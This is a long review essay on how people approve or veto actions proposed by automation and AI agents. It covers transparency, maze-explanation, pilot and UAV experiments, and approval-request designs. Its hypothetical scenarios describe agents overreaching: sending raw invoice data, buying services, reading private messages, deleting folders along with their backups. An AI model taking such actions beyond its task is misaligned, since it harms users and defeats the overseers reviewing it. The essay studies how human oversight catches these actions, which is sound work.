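In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) found that operators performed better when an agent revealed more about its aims, reasoning and expectations, and that their workload and response time did not rise. The operators directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the agent recommended one plan and offered another as its second choice. Each operator completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as what the commander intended, made the recommended plan wrong.

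Trust also rose with transparency here, as performance did. In the first convoy experiment, the best performers trusted the agent least, and in the second, neither trust nor performance changed much. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding information about the agent's uncertainty did not raise trust further. A useful reason can apparently raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what people learn from it about the agent.

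Mercado's operators also had an advantage over most approvers. If they doubted the recommended plan, they could compare it with a second choice shown on the screen, whereas a developer who doubts a proposed deletion usually sees only a button to refuse it.

Reviews report that greater transparency can go with more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, covers studies of all three outcomes. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review and tests of systems that steer ships away from collisions. In those tests, transparency affected people's situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload.

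These reviews are good evidence against the view that explanations always make people worse supervisors. They are weaker evidence about rationales, because "transparency" also covers displays of an agent's goals, predictions and uncertainty. And accurate use includes both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, so it can improve even if people reject bad advice no more often.

### How these tasks differ from ordinary approval

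Conditions in the convoy experiments favoured careful checking. Operators had just trained for the task and passed a test on it. Once they acknowledged a proposal, the simulation paused until they decided. The researchers wrote the agent's reasons in advance, and each one named the danger the operator needed to look into. An AI agent that writes its own reasons may leave out a fact the operator needs.

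The largest difference is probably how often the agent was wrong. A third of RoboLeader's proposals were bad, and people demand more evidence before refusing a proposal when bad ones are rare. If only 1% had been bad, and operators had kept their sensitivity from the first experiment but raised their veto thresholds as much as signal detection theory recommends, those who saw the reason would have caught about 19% of bad proposals instead of 81%. Those who saw only the proposal would have caught well under 1%.

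### When checking is cheaper than solving the problem

The convoy results seem to conflict with the experiments in which explanations made people accept right and wrong answers alike. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a way to reconcile the two. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. Many people will accept an answer without checking it if checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, but more of them will check if the explanation makes checking much easier.

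In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

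The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. In 10-by-10 mazes, the path made no difference, as the researchers had predicted, because people could solve those mazes almost as easily as they could check the path. The researchers had also expected a benefit at 25 by 25 but didn't find one, so an explanation may have to save a lot of effort before it changes what people do.

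The next experiment varied how hard the explanation was to check but kept its information the same. Some people received the path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the path drawn on the maze, and about as many as people with no explanation. This is the best evidence for the theory, because both groups with an explanation had the same steps to check. It also counts against the idea that any explanation makes an AI more persuasive, since the written directions did not increase wrong approvals.

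In a test with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent. This supports the other half of the theory, that people check more when being right is worth more to them.

When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. This result is of limited use, because the display relied on the software already having the information that the path was illegal. An agent with equally clear information about a bad deletion would presumably not propose it.

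### Explanations that people can verify

Fok and Weld (2023) generalized this idea in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take a long time to find but little time to check.

To support the claim, they sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and checked whether people and the AI together did better than either did alone. The combination did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, and in three of the other 24. In those three, two of which came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

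The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results had already been published. Knowing that an explanation worked makes it easier to decide that it allowed verification. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance and deliberately varied how much effort checking took.

Fok and Weld also argue that it largely doesn't matter whether an explanation is faithful. A person can follow a path through a maze without knowing how the AI found it. Their argument holds when the explanation contains everything needed to check the answer, but an agent's rationale may not.

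The theory accounts for much of the conflicting evidence. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the review. Assessing a written argument about a logic question can take about as much effort as answering the question. In the first convoy experiment, by contrast, the reason named a danger that operators could look up in the commander's messages. This may be why the reason helped, although Wright and colleagues did not test that explanation.

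More recent work suggests that making answers easy to check isn't always enough. With Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface, people rejected wrong answers faster but didn't catch a larger share of them. The 2026 experiment with language-model answers that people couldn't verify mostly fits the theory. But its dual explanations did improve people's judgement, so explanations can sometimes help even without a direct check.

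### Two reasons for deleting a folder

Suppose the coding agent could give either of these reasons for deleting "export-old":

- "These files are no longer needed."
- "No file here was opened since March; see the access log."

"These files are no longer needed" gives the developer nothing to test because it repeats the conclusion behind the proposal. To find out whether it is true, the developer would have to ask the people who might need the files, just as they would if no reason had been given.

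An entry from May in the log would show the developer that the claim about March is false. The log could also show something the agent didn't mention, such as that the finance department opened every file in March of both this year and last year. The developer might then wonder whether somebody will need the files next March.

The difference can change whether a check is worth making. The table shows the average time each check would save, after subtracting the time it takes, based on the earlier figures of 40 hours to rebuild the accounts and five minutes to get a reliable answer from a colleague. In this example, reading the log takes 30 seconds and exposes half of all bad deletions.

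| Share of deletions that are bad | Ask a colleague | Read the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Loses 2.6 minutes | Saves 0.7 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | Saves 19 minutes | Saves 11.5 minutes |

When one deletion in 1,000 is bad, asking a colleague takes more time than it saves, but reading the log is worthwhile. A rationale that points to the log therefore gives a busy developer a reason to check a deletion they would otherwise have simply approved.

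When one in 100 deletions is bad, the same rationale can do harm if the developer reads the log and stops there, because asking a colleague would have saved more. Even after the log shows nothing suspicious, about one deletion in 200 is still bad, which is often enough to justify a five-minute question to a colleague. But a developer who has just confirmed the agent's claim may feel that they have already checked.

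A failed check doesn't prove the proposal is bad, either. An overnight backup program might have opened every file yesterday, which would make the claim about March false even if nobody needs the folder. Fok and Weld point out that a maze can have a valid route even when the AI's path goes through a wall. A developer who vetoed every deletion whose rationale was false would therefore reject some good ones.

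The link also has to open the server's own log, because a summary written by the agent would only repeat the agent's claim.

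## Approving under time pressure

In the convoy experiments, the simulation paused until the operator decided, but a pilot who receives a proposal during a descent has to answer while the aircraft keeps moving. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested approval under these conditions in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control to change altitude, speed or route. The automation acted on a clearance only if the pilot agreed.

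Every descent contained a conflict, meaning a problem with a clearance or with how the automation would carry it out. The pilots faced 240 bad proposals in total, whereas the Michigan drivers had faced none. The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

### Wrong goals and wrong methods

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. One is a goal conflict, in which the clearance itself is wrong because it breaks a regulation or another restriction on the flight, or because it is impossible to follow. For example, a controller might tell a crew flying at 9,000 feet to descend to 11,000. The pilot can detect this conflict by comparing the clearance with the altimeter.

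In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does it in an unexpected way. The flight computers that delete altitude limits when the pilot changes runway do more than expected. Olson explains that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, so the designers assumed the pilot would want to plan the descent again. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller expects the aircraft to keep to the same limits, and a pilot who hasn't noticed the deletion will break them.

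Pilots in the experiment were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, especially those in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. If they are right, the pilots' main problem was low sensitivity, which a warning to be more suspicious would not have fixed.

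Airline pilots probably face far fewer than one conflict per descent in ordinary work. Because people miss more problems when problems are rare, pilots might miss a larger share on real flights. But they might also be more careful than in a simulator, because mistakes on real flights can endanger people.

### What made conflicts harder to catch

Olson cites a review which found that people under time pressure use less information or treat it more superficially, give even more weight to the sources they consider important, and tend to settle on one strategy. An approver who reads only the first line of a request is doing all three.

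Olson's example is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew had accepted an unexpected offer of a straight-in approach and had little time to prepare. They needed to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R" in the flight computer, which selected a beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction from the airport. The crew took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft was far off course, and it crashed in the mountains. A single accident can't separate the effects of haste and confusing names, but time pressure reduced detection in the simulator experiment, which varied it deliberately.

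When the system automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer and autopilot, pilots were also less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. They had become less aware of the aircraft's current altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them responded late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was doing what they had approved. Approvers who plan to correct mistakes afterwards may have the same trouble, because if they did not understand the proposal, they may not recognise its effects.

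Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were less likely to detect the automation's inappropriate behaviour than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. This is plausible, but the experiment had only 30 pilots, so the groups must have been small.

The researchers also compared text displays with graphic ones. Olson's doctoral thesis on this research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), does not list the display among the main factors that contributed to missed conflicts.

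The thesis lists high trust in air traffic control as a contributor to poor detection, because pilots who trust the controller have less reason to question a clearance. Low trust in the automation also contributed, which is surprising if distrust makes people more vigilant. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and so know less about how it behaves, but this is a guess.

The result for trust in controllers matters for AI agents because a rationale can mention a person. If the coding agent writes that the head of finance asked for the folder to be deleted, the developer may approve because they trust the head of finance, without checking whether that person made the request or meant this folder.

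### Preferring control and exercising it

Olson and Sarter had also run the survey in which airline pilots preferred management by consent, mainly because it gave them control. Pilots in the simulator had this control but often agreed to actions whose effects they did not understand. Preferring a form of control is therefore no evidence that people exercise it. The survey and the experiment may have involved different pilots, but all of them flew airliners, and nothing suggests that those in the simulator valued control less.

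The surveyed pilots' shift towards management by exception under high workload or time pressure would save them work when they have least time for it. But actions would also go ahead by default when pilots are least likely to notice a problem. The experiment tested only management by consent, so it can't show whether pilots would have caught more or fewer conflicts under management by exception.

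Their similar shift for less critical tasks is easier to defend, because a mistake there costs little.

Vetoing an action can also create more work, because the pilot then has to tell the system what to do instead. Many of the surveyed pilots said that overriding the automation was too difficult, others said it was too easy, and some said both. Olson reports that over 75% of the problems pilots described with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, and the rest concerned taking over by hand. Having to give new instructions makes a false veto worse, so the best veto threshold is higher.

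### When the approver doesn't answer

Silence holds up good and bad proposals alike under management by consent, and lets both through under management by exception.

The difference depends on how many requests the approver gets to. Write *q* for the share of requests that the approver examines in time, and *C* for the catch rate on those requests. If the approver is equally careful in both arrangements, the share of bad proposals that the system carries out is

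*q*(1 − *C*) under management by consent, and

1 − *qC* under management by exception.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 1 − *q*, the share of requests that nobody examined. An approver who examines every request in time gets the same result from both arrangements.

Suppose a busy developer examines 60% of requests properly, catches half of the bad proposals among them and wrongly vetoes 5% of the good ones. The first two rows of the table show what happens if the developer never answers the other 40%.

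| Arrangement | Bad proposals carried out | Good proposals not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, and the other requests wait | 30% | 43% |
| Exception, and the other actions go ahead | 70% | 3% |
| Consent, and the developer approves the rest unread | 70% | 3% |

Management by consent looks much safer in the first row, but it delays 43% of the good proposals. A developer with a deadline won't tolerate that for long when one click restarts the stopped agent. If the developer clears the backlog by approving everything, the result is the third row, which is the same as management by exception, although the log records a person's approval for every action.

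Consent therefore protects a busy approver only if they can leave requests waiting. The developer usually could, since a server that is short of space generally doesn't need immediate attention, but a pilot in a descent often can't because the controller is expecting an answer.

The calculation assumes that people are equally careful in both arrangements, which may be wrong. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, operators checked more when the aid would act without them. A countdown could make people check sooner, or just leave them less time to check. The 7 seconds' notice in the Michigan drives would rarely be enough to open a log, let alone ask a colleague.

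### Supervising several aircraft at once

Researchers have compared the two arrangements most directly in simulations where one person supervises several unmanned aircraft. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested manual control, management by consent and management by exception with up to four aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent gave the best performance and the best awareness of the situation. But its advantage over management by exception disappeared in a later study by Ruff and other colleagues.

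Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment shows more clearly what can happen to a wrong action when the supervisor is busy. Twelve people, mostly students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy a list of targets at set times. They were split into four groups of three, each with a different amount of automation. In the most automated group, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons automatically, but the operator could veto the action using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. In the other three groups, the operator had to order each weapon to arm and fire.

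During the mission, commanders sometimes removed a target from the list and announced it in a chat window. An operator with the most automated system then had to match the message to the right aircraft and veto the attack in time. The original order to fire had been sound, and the box would have looked like all the others.

Each operator completed one session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13, some of which came within a minute of each other. In total, operators destroyed one wrong target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones, a significant difference (*p* = .034). The busier sessions offered more chances to make this mistake, nominally three per person compared with two, but the error rate was also higher, at roughly 19% compared with 4%. These rates are approximate because some operators never guided an aircraft to the relevant target.

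The evidence about the veto itself is weaker. In the full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that management by exception did best on several measures but had more cases of an aircraft destroying a friendly target. Cummings and Mitchell take this as a sign of automation bias and complacency, and suggest that management by exception may suit reconnaissance better than releasing weapons.

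However, the number of wrong targets destroyed did not differ significantly between the four groups, and each group had only three people. The group with the least automation also destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups in the middle. Nothing fired in that group without an operator's order, so those errors can't be explained by operators failing to object. Busy people can also order a wrong action themselves after missing a message, rather than just letting one happen.

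Operators who had only a veto also scored highest on questions about what was happening at the time, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .084). They may have scored higher because they had fewer actions to perform and more time to watch. Like the drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it, they may have known the situation well without using that knowledge to stop a mistake.

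The experiment had no true consent condition. The closest was a system that predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its operators performed worst when there were many unexpected events. They made too many requests to delay attacks, which added to their work when they were already overloaded. This problem came from how people used a particular planning aid, so it is weak evidence about approval in general.

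Some operators coped with overload by dropping part of the job. One of them concentrated on two of the four aircraft at a time and missed three targets. An operator who tried to manage all four left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, and missed six targets. An approver with too many requests may likewise do better to examine the few that matter most and let the rest wait. That works under management by consent, where actions need approval, but under management by exception the neglected actions go ahead without it.

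Heavy automation doesn't always lead to careless supervision. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a review of experiments for the US Air Force, reports that people planning routes with more automation took longer to finish because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid's suggestions. Their checking is encouraging, but it used up the time the automation was supposed to save.

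Later experiments in the same series had people assign jobs to aircraft and then change the aircraft's routes. People did better when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that people with mixed levels lost track of what the automation was set to do. The experiments did not mix consent with exception, but doing so seems likely to cause the same confusion. If a coding agent waits for approval before deleting files but sends emails after a 30-second countdown, a busy developer may ignore a request to send an email, thinking the agent will wait for an answer.

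### What a reason leaves out

A short rationale can help the approver understand what an action is for. This would sometimes have helped pilots, since Olson points out that cockpit automation shows much more about what it is doing than why. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched on go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew kept trying to land and could not work out why the aircraft was resisting their inputs. It stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A message such as "Climbing because go-around mode is on" might have helped the crew understand what was happening.

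A stated goal can also expose a goal conflict. If the system proposes to "descend to 11,000 feet, as cleared", a pilot at 9,000 feet can spot the mistake by comparing the two altitudes. Under time pressure the pilot may still not compare them, but doing so takes only a glance.

For an implementation conflict, the same kind of message can be true but useless. "Changing to the parallel runway, as cleared" gives a goal the pilot shares and a reason the controller would confirm. To catch the problem, the pilot has to know that the computer will also delete the altitude limits, or think to look for side effects. These pilots didn't anticipate everything the automation would do, and a statement of its purpose doesn't tell them what else it will change.

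The developer can face the same problem even if the finance department has agreed that "export-old" can go. Suppose the agent deletes folders with a clean-up tool that also erases their backups, because its designers assumed that nobody wants a backup of a deleted folder. The agent's rationale is that no program has opened the folder for ninety days, and the developer confirms this in the log. They approve the deletion partly because they believe they could restore the folder if anyone complained. The rationale is accurate and the goal is acceptable, but the developer doesn't expect the action to erase the backup too.

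A request could list the action's consequences as well as its reason, if the agent knows them. The agent can also ask the developer whether to keep the backups. Olson's flight computers could not ask the pilot whether to keep the altitude limits, so their designers had to guess. But the agent has to recognise that there is something to ask about, and a developer in a hurry may answer that question as quickly as the original approval request.

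## Changes to the request that help people catch errors

In the last example, the developer confirmed an accurate rationale, but the request didn't mention that the clean-up tool would also erase the backup. The agent's maker could add that effect to the request. It could also let developers set rules beforehand, withhold the rationale until they have formed a view, plant test errors among the requests, or ask for approval less often. Researchers have tested some of these changes on people approving an agent's actions, and others only on different kinds of decisions.

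| Change | Part of the decision it affects | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Show the action's consequences | The evidence the approver has | Simulated approval of agent actions |
| Set rules in advance | When the person decides | Simulated approval of agent actions |
| Form a view before reading the rationale | The approver's own search | Decisions made with AI advice |
| Plant bad proposals | The veto threshold | Borrowed from airport screening |
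| Ask less often | Attention and the veto threshold | Agent tasks, but mostly on time saved |

### Showing what the action will do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of an approval request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, the approver has to connect the file to the rows it came from and to the user's original instruction.

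The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer saw one version of the request and judged 12 proposals, six of them bad, which gave 960 decisions in all. The versions differed in what they showed:

- **Short description:** a brief statement of the next action.
- **Exact action:** the same, with details such as the file and the recipient.
- **Full log:** the exact action, the user's original instruction and every earlier step in time order.
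- **Linked statement:** the same facts as the full log, with a sentence above the buttons that connected the relevant steps. In the invoice scenario, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It did not judge whether this broke the user's instruction, and participants could open the log entries behind it.

In the table, sensitivity (*d′*) and the veto threshold (*k*) are approximate because they are calculated from the pooled answers of the 20 people who saw each version.

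| Version | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals vetoed | *d′* | *k* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 38.6 s |
| Linked statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 33.2 s |

People with more evidence were better at telling bad proposals from good ones, but they were also more willing to veto. They rejected 17 of 120 good proposals with the linked statement, compared with 10 of 120 with the short description. If their threshold for vetoing had stayed at 1.4, the increase in sensitivity would have raised the share of bad proposals they caught from 45% to about 65%. The actual share was 76%, so roughly a third of the gain came from being more willing to reject any proposal, good or bad.

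Most of the improvement came from adding information. Participants approved 66 bad proposals with the short description, 39 with the full log, and 29 with a statement that connected the facts in the log. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the statement reduced wrongful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so connecting the facts may not have helped. The statement seemed to save a few seconds compared with the log, but compared with the short description, it doubled the median decision time and raised the average workload score from 27.3 to 43.0.

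Half of the proposals were bad, which inflated the catch rates, as in the convoy experiments. If only 1% had been bad and participants had raised their thresholds to match, they would have caught about 3% of the bad ones with the linked statement and almost none with the short description.

The linked statements in the experiment were also correct. In a real product, software would have to derive them from a record of what the agent had done. Hossain and colleagues built such software, which does not use the agent's own account. In a separate test without participants, it detected 107 of 120 violations. An approver used to accurate statements might not look for violations the software missed, and the researchers recommend testing people with deliberately wrong statements. The statement also gave no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved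 7 of 30 bad proposals with each.

A request that read "deletes export-old and its only backup" would probably have stopped the developer from approving it. But a record of the agent's steps could not show that the finance department opens the folder once a year, because such a record covers only what the agent did.

### Setting rules in advance

Thinking about backups is hard for a developer with a full disk and a deadline. They could instead decide what the agent may do beforehand, when they aren't under pressure, and let software apply the decision later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with case-by-case approval.

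The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond those tasks. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

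| Outcome | Approve every action | Model chooses what to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions refused when the person was asked | 60% | 54% | 33% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and they did not save a statistically significant amount of time. People in all three groups still reported a high sense of control. Airline pilots similarly valued their power of consent, though they often failed to use it well.

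The rules mostly postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the overreaching actions came back to them as ordinary requests. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, but a participant might still have welcomed it. For example, the assistant asked 31 people in the rules group about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them agreed. Other approvals are harder to excuse. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle some of the same actions. The assistant later made 56 requests for actions to which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them.

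It isn't clear why people refused less often when the request came from their own rule. The strictest participants could avoid requests by choosing "never", which would leave more permissive people to answer them. That could explain part of the low refusal rate, but not the overall result, which also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rules group, but excluding them made the difference from case-by-case approval slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

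Firm rules did better where people wrote them. "Allow" and "never" rules together covered 46 overreaching actions and blocked 31, or 67%. People who write firm rules may be stricter, so this doesn't show that everyone should write them. "Never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions, about 3% of the group's total.

Part of the difficulty was that the rules were broad. A rule against all spending would have stopped the assistant from booking the ride to the airport that the user wanted. But only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for private information, which no task required, though they couldn't have known that in advance. For the developer, "ask before deleting" would lead to the same request about "export-old". A narrower rule, such as "never delete a folder and its backup on the same day", would settle some cases in advance, provided that the software can tell when it applies.

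### Forming a view before reading the rationale

If a rationale replaces the approver's own search for errors, a designer could make people start that search before they see the rationale. Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function. It interrupts quick acceptance with a delay, a checklist or a question the person has to answer first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people online. For each picture of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but identified the right ingredient only three quarters of the time. Some people saw its advice immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or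 click a button to reveal it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under the forcing designs. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. For the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement, people followed bad advice 30% of the time when they saw it from the start and 26% under the forcing designs, but this difference was not significant.

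These figures combine the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer committing to an answer over waiting half a minute. Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the questions, including those where the advice was right, so people seem to have done better when the advice was bad but slightly worse when it was good. That trade-off would look worse to an approver who sees one bad proposal in a hundred. The benefit, when measured on the whole decision, was also clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

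Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether it matters if people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two later experiments in which participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, software used in Catalonia to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. RisCanvi gives its assessment first, and officials then confirm or change it. In the first experiment, 150 people each judged three cases, and the AI contradicted the testimony in the last one. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they received it before making their own judgement.

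Other tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans for writing tasks, along with drafts based on the plans, and put an error in three of the five plans. After a first look, some participants had to name an assumption behind a step. Others had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and a third group did both. People who named assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the "what if" question, but no group differed significantly from people who just pressed "Proceed". The main accuracy results are also unstable, since the assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw figures but the lowest after adjustment for differences between people and tasks.

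*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial without AI in which a debiasing exercise also failed to make physicians' diagnoses more accurate, although the physicians believed it worked.

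Ghosh's plans come closest to an agent's proposals, but participants judged them together with a finished draft and weren't approving an action. Asking people to commit to a view first would also need adapting, because an approver can't form a view about a deletion without seeing the proposal. The coding agent could show only the command, ask the developer what they would want to know before approving it, and then give its rationale. A developer who had just typed "does anyone else use this folder?" might notice that the agent's rationale, that the folder hasn't been used for ninety days, doesn't answer the question. None of these experiments tested this sequence, and a developer who had to answer such a question fifty times a day would soon do so without thinking.

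### Planting bad proposals

When bad proposals are rare, approvers want more evidence before refusing one, so one remedy is to make bad proposals more common. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners don't know which bags it has altered. After a screener responds, a message shows whether they caught or missed a projected threat, and supervisors can use the results to track performance.

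An agent company could plant errors among real requests in the same way. If the approver accepted one, the software would cancel the action and explain the test. The approver would then get quick feedback, which ordinary approvals rarely provide, and programmers caught more silent defects after seeing their earlier results.

Signal detection theory can suggest how far seeded errors might move the threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold that saved the developer the most time caught 22% of bad deletions when one in 100 was bad. Suppose that one request in 20 is a seeded error, and that missing one is as unpleasant as making a real mistake. The share of bad proposals rises to about 6%, the best threshold falls from 2.28 to 1.06, and the developer catches 67% of real bad deletions. They also wrongly veto 15% of good ones, up from 1%, because the seeded errors lower the threshold without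 changing sensitivity.

The company would plant about 526 errors for every 10,000 real requests, enough to estimate the catch rate for planted errors to within about four percentage points.

The rate for real errors could be quite different. If the planted proposals are cruder than real ones, people will learn to recognise them and the company's measured rate will be too high. In the Berlin life-support experiment, operators who had seen the aid miss faults in training became better at noticing missed faults but no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Planting only bad deletions might therefore do little to help people catch emails to the wrong person. In the example above, more than four in five bad proposals would be tests, and a developer might start to assume that every alarming request is a test.

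Researchers have measured how well people supervising agents detect bad proposals by planting some, as Anthropic did with commands. Using planted proposals to improve detection is still only an idea, borrowed from baggage screening. Even there, real bombs are so rare that catching more projected images of bombs is difficult to translate into catching more real ones.

### Asking less often

Some users turn requests off altogether. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for fewer requests by comparing a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The reviewer who gets five hundred may tire and let more bad actions through, even though that system looks safer. The paper supports this with modelling but does not test it on reviewers.

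A sandbox can remove many of the requests that people would otherwise have to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could run commands inside one without asking. The sandbox protects the user only if someone has set its limits correctly.

Removing safe requests also changes the best threshold, because bad proposals make up a larger share of the rest. The table shows this for 10,000 actions by the developer's agent, 100 of which are bad. As before, the developer loses 24 minutes to a false veto, and a bad deletion wastes 40 hours, including four of the developer's. The last row assumes that the company stops asking for approval of 84% of actions, all of them good.

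| Arrangement | Bad actions approved | Good actions vetoed | Total hours lost | Developer's own hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 78 | 112 | 3,170 | 360 |
| Ask about everything and plant errors | 33 | 1,440 | 1,890 | 710 |
| Ask about 1,600 actions | 32 | 231 | 1,360 | 220 |

Planting errors helps the company but leaves the developer worse off, while asking for approval less often helps both. Counting the time spent reading requests, which the table leaves out, would favour asking less often even more. But the table's last row overstates the benefit. The good actions still sent for approval would be the more serious ones, which look more like bad ones, so sensitivity would probably fall. Any bad action that the company wrongly classed as safe would also go ahead without approval.

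Yan's experiment was a small test of this idea and didn't show the expected gain. When a model chose what to ask about, people received 10 requests, of which seven overreached, and they refused 54% of those seven. People who received all 18 requests refused 60%. Eighteen requests are too few to tire anyone much, so this isn't good evidence about fatigue. But the higher share of unwanted actions among the 10 requests should also have made people more willing to refuse, and apparently it didn't.

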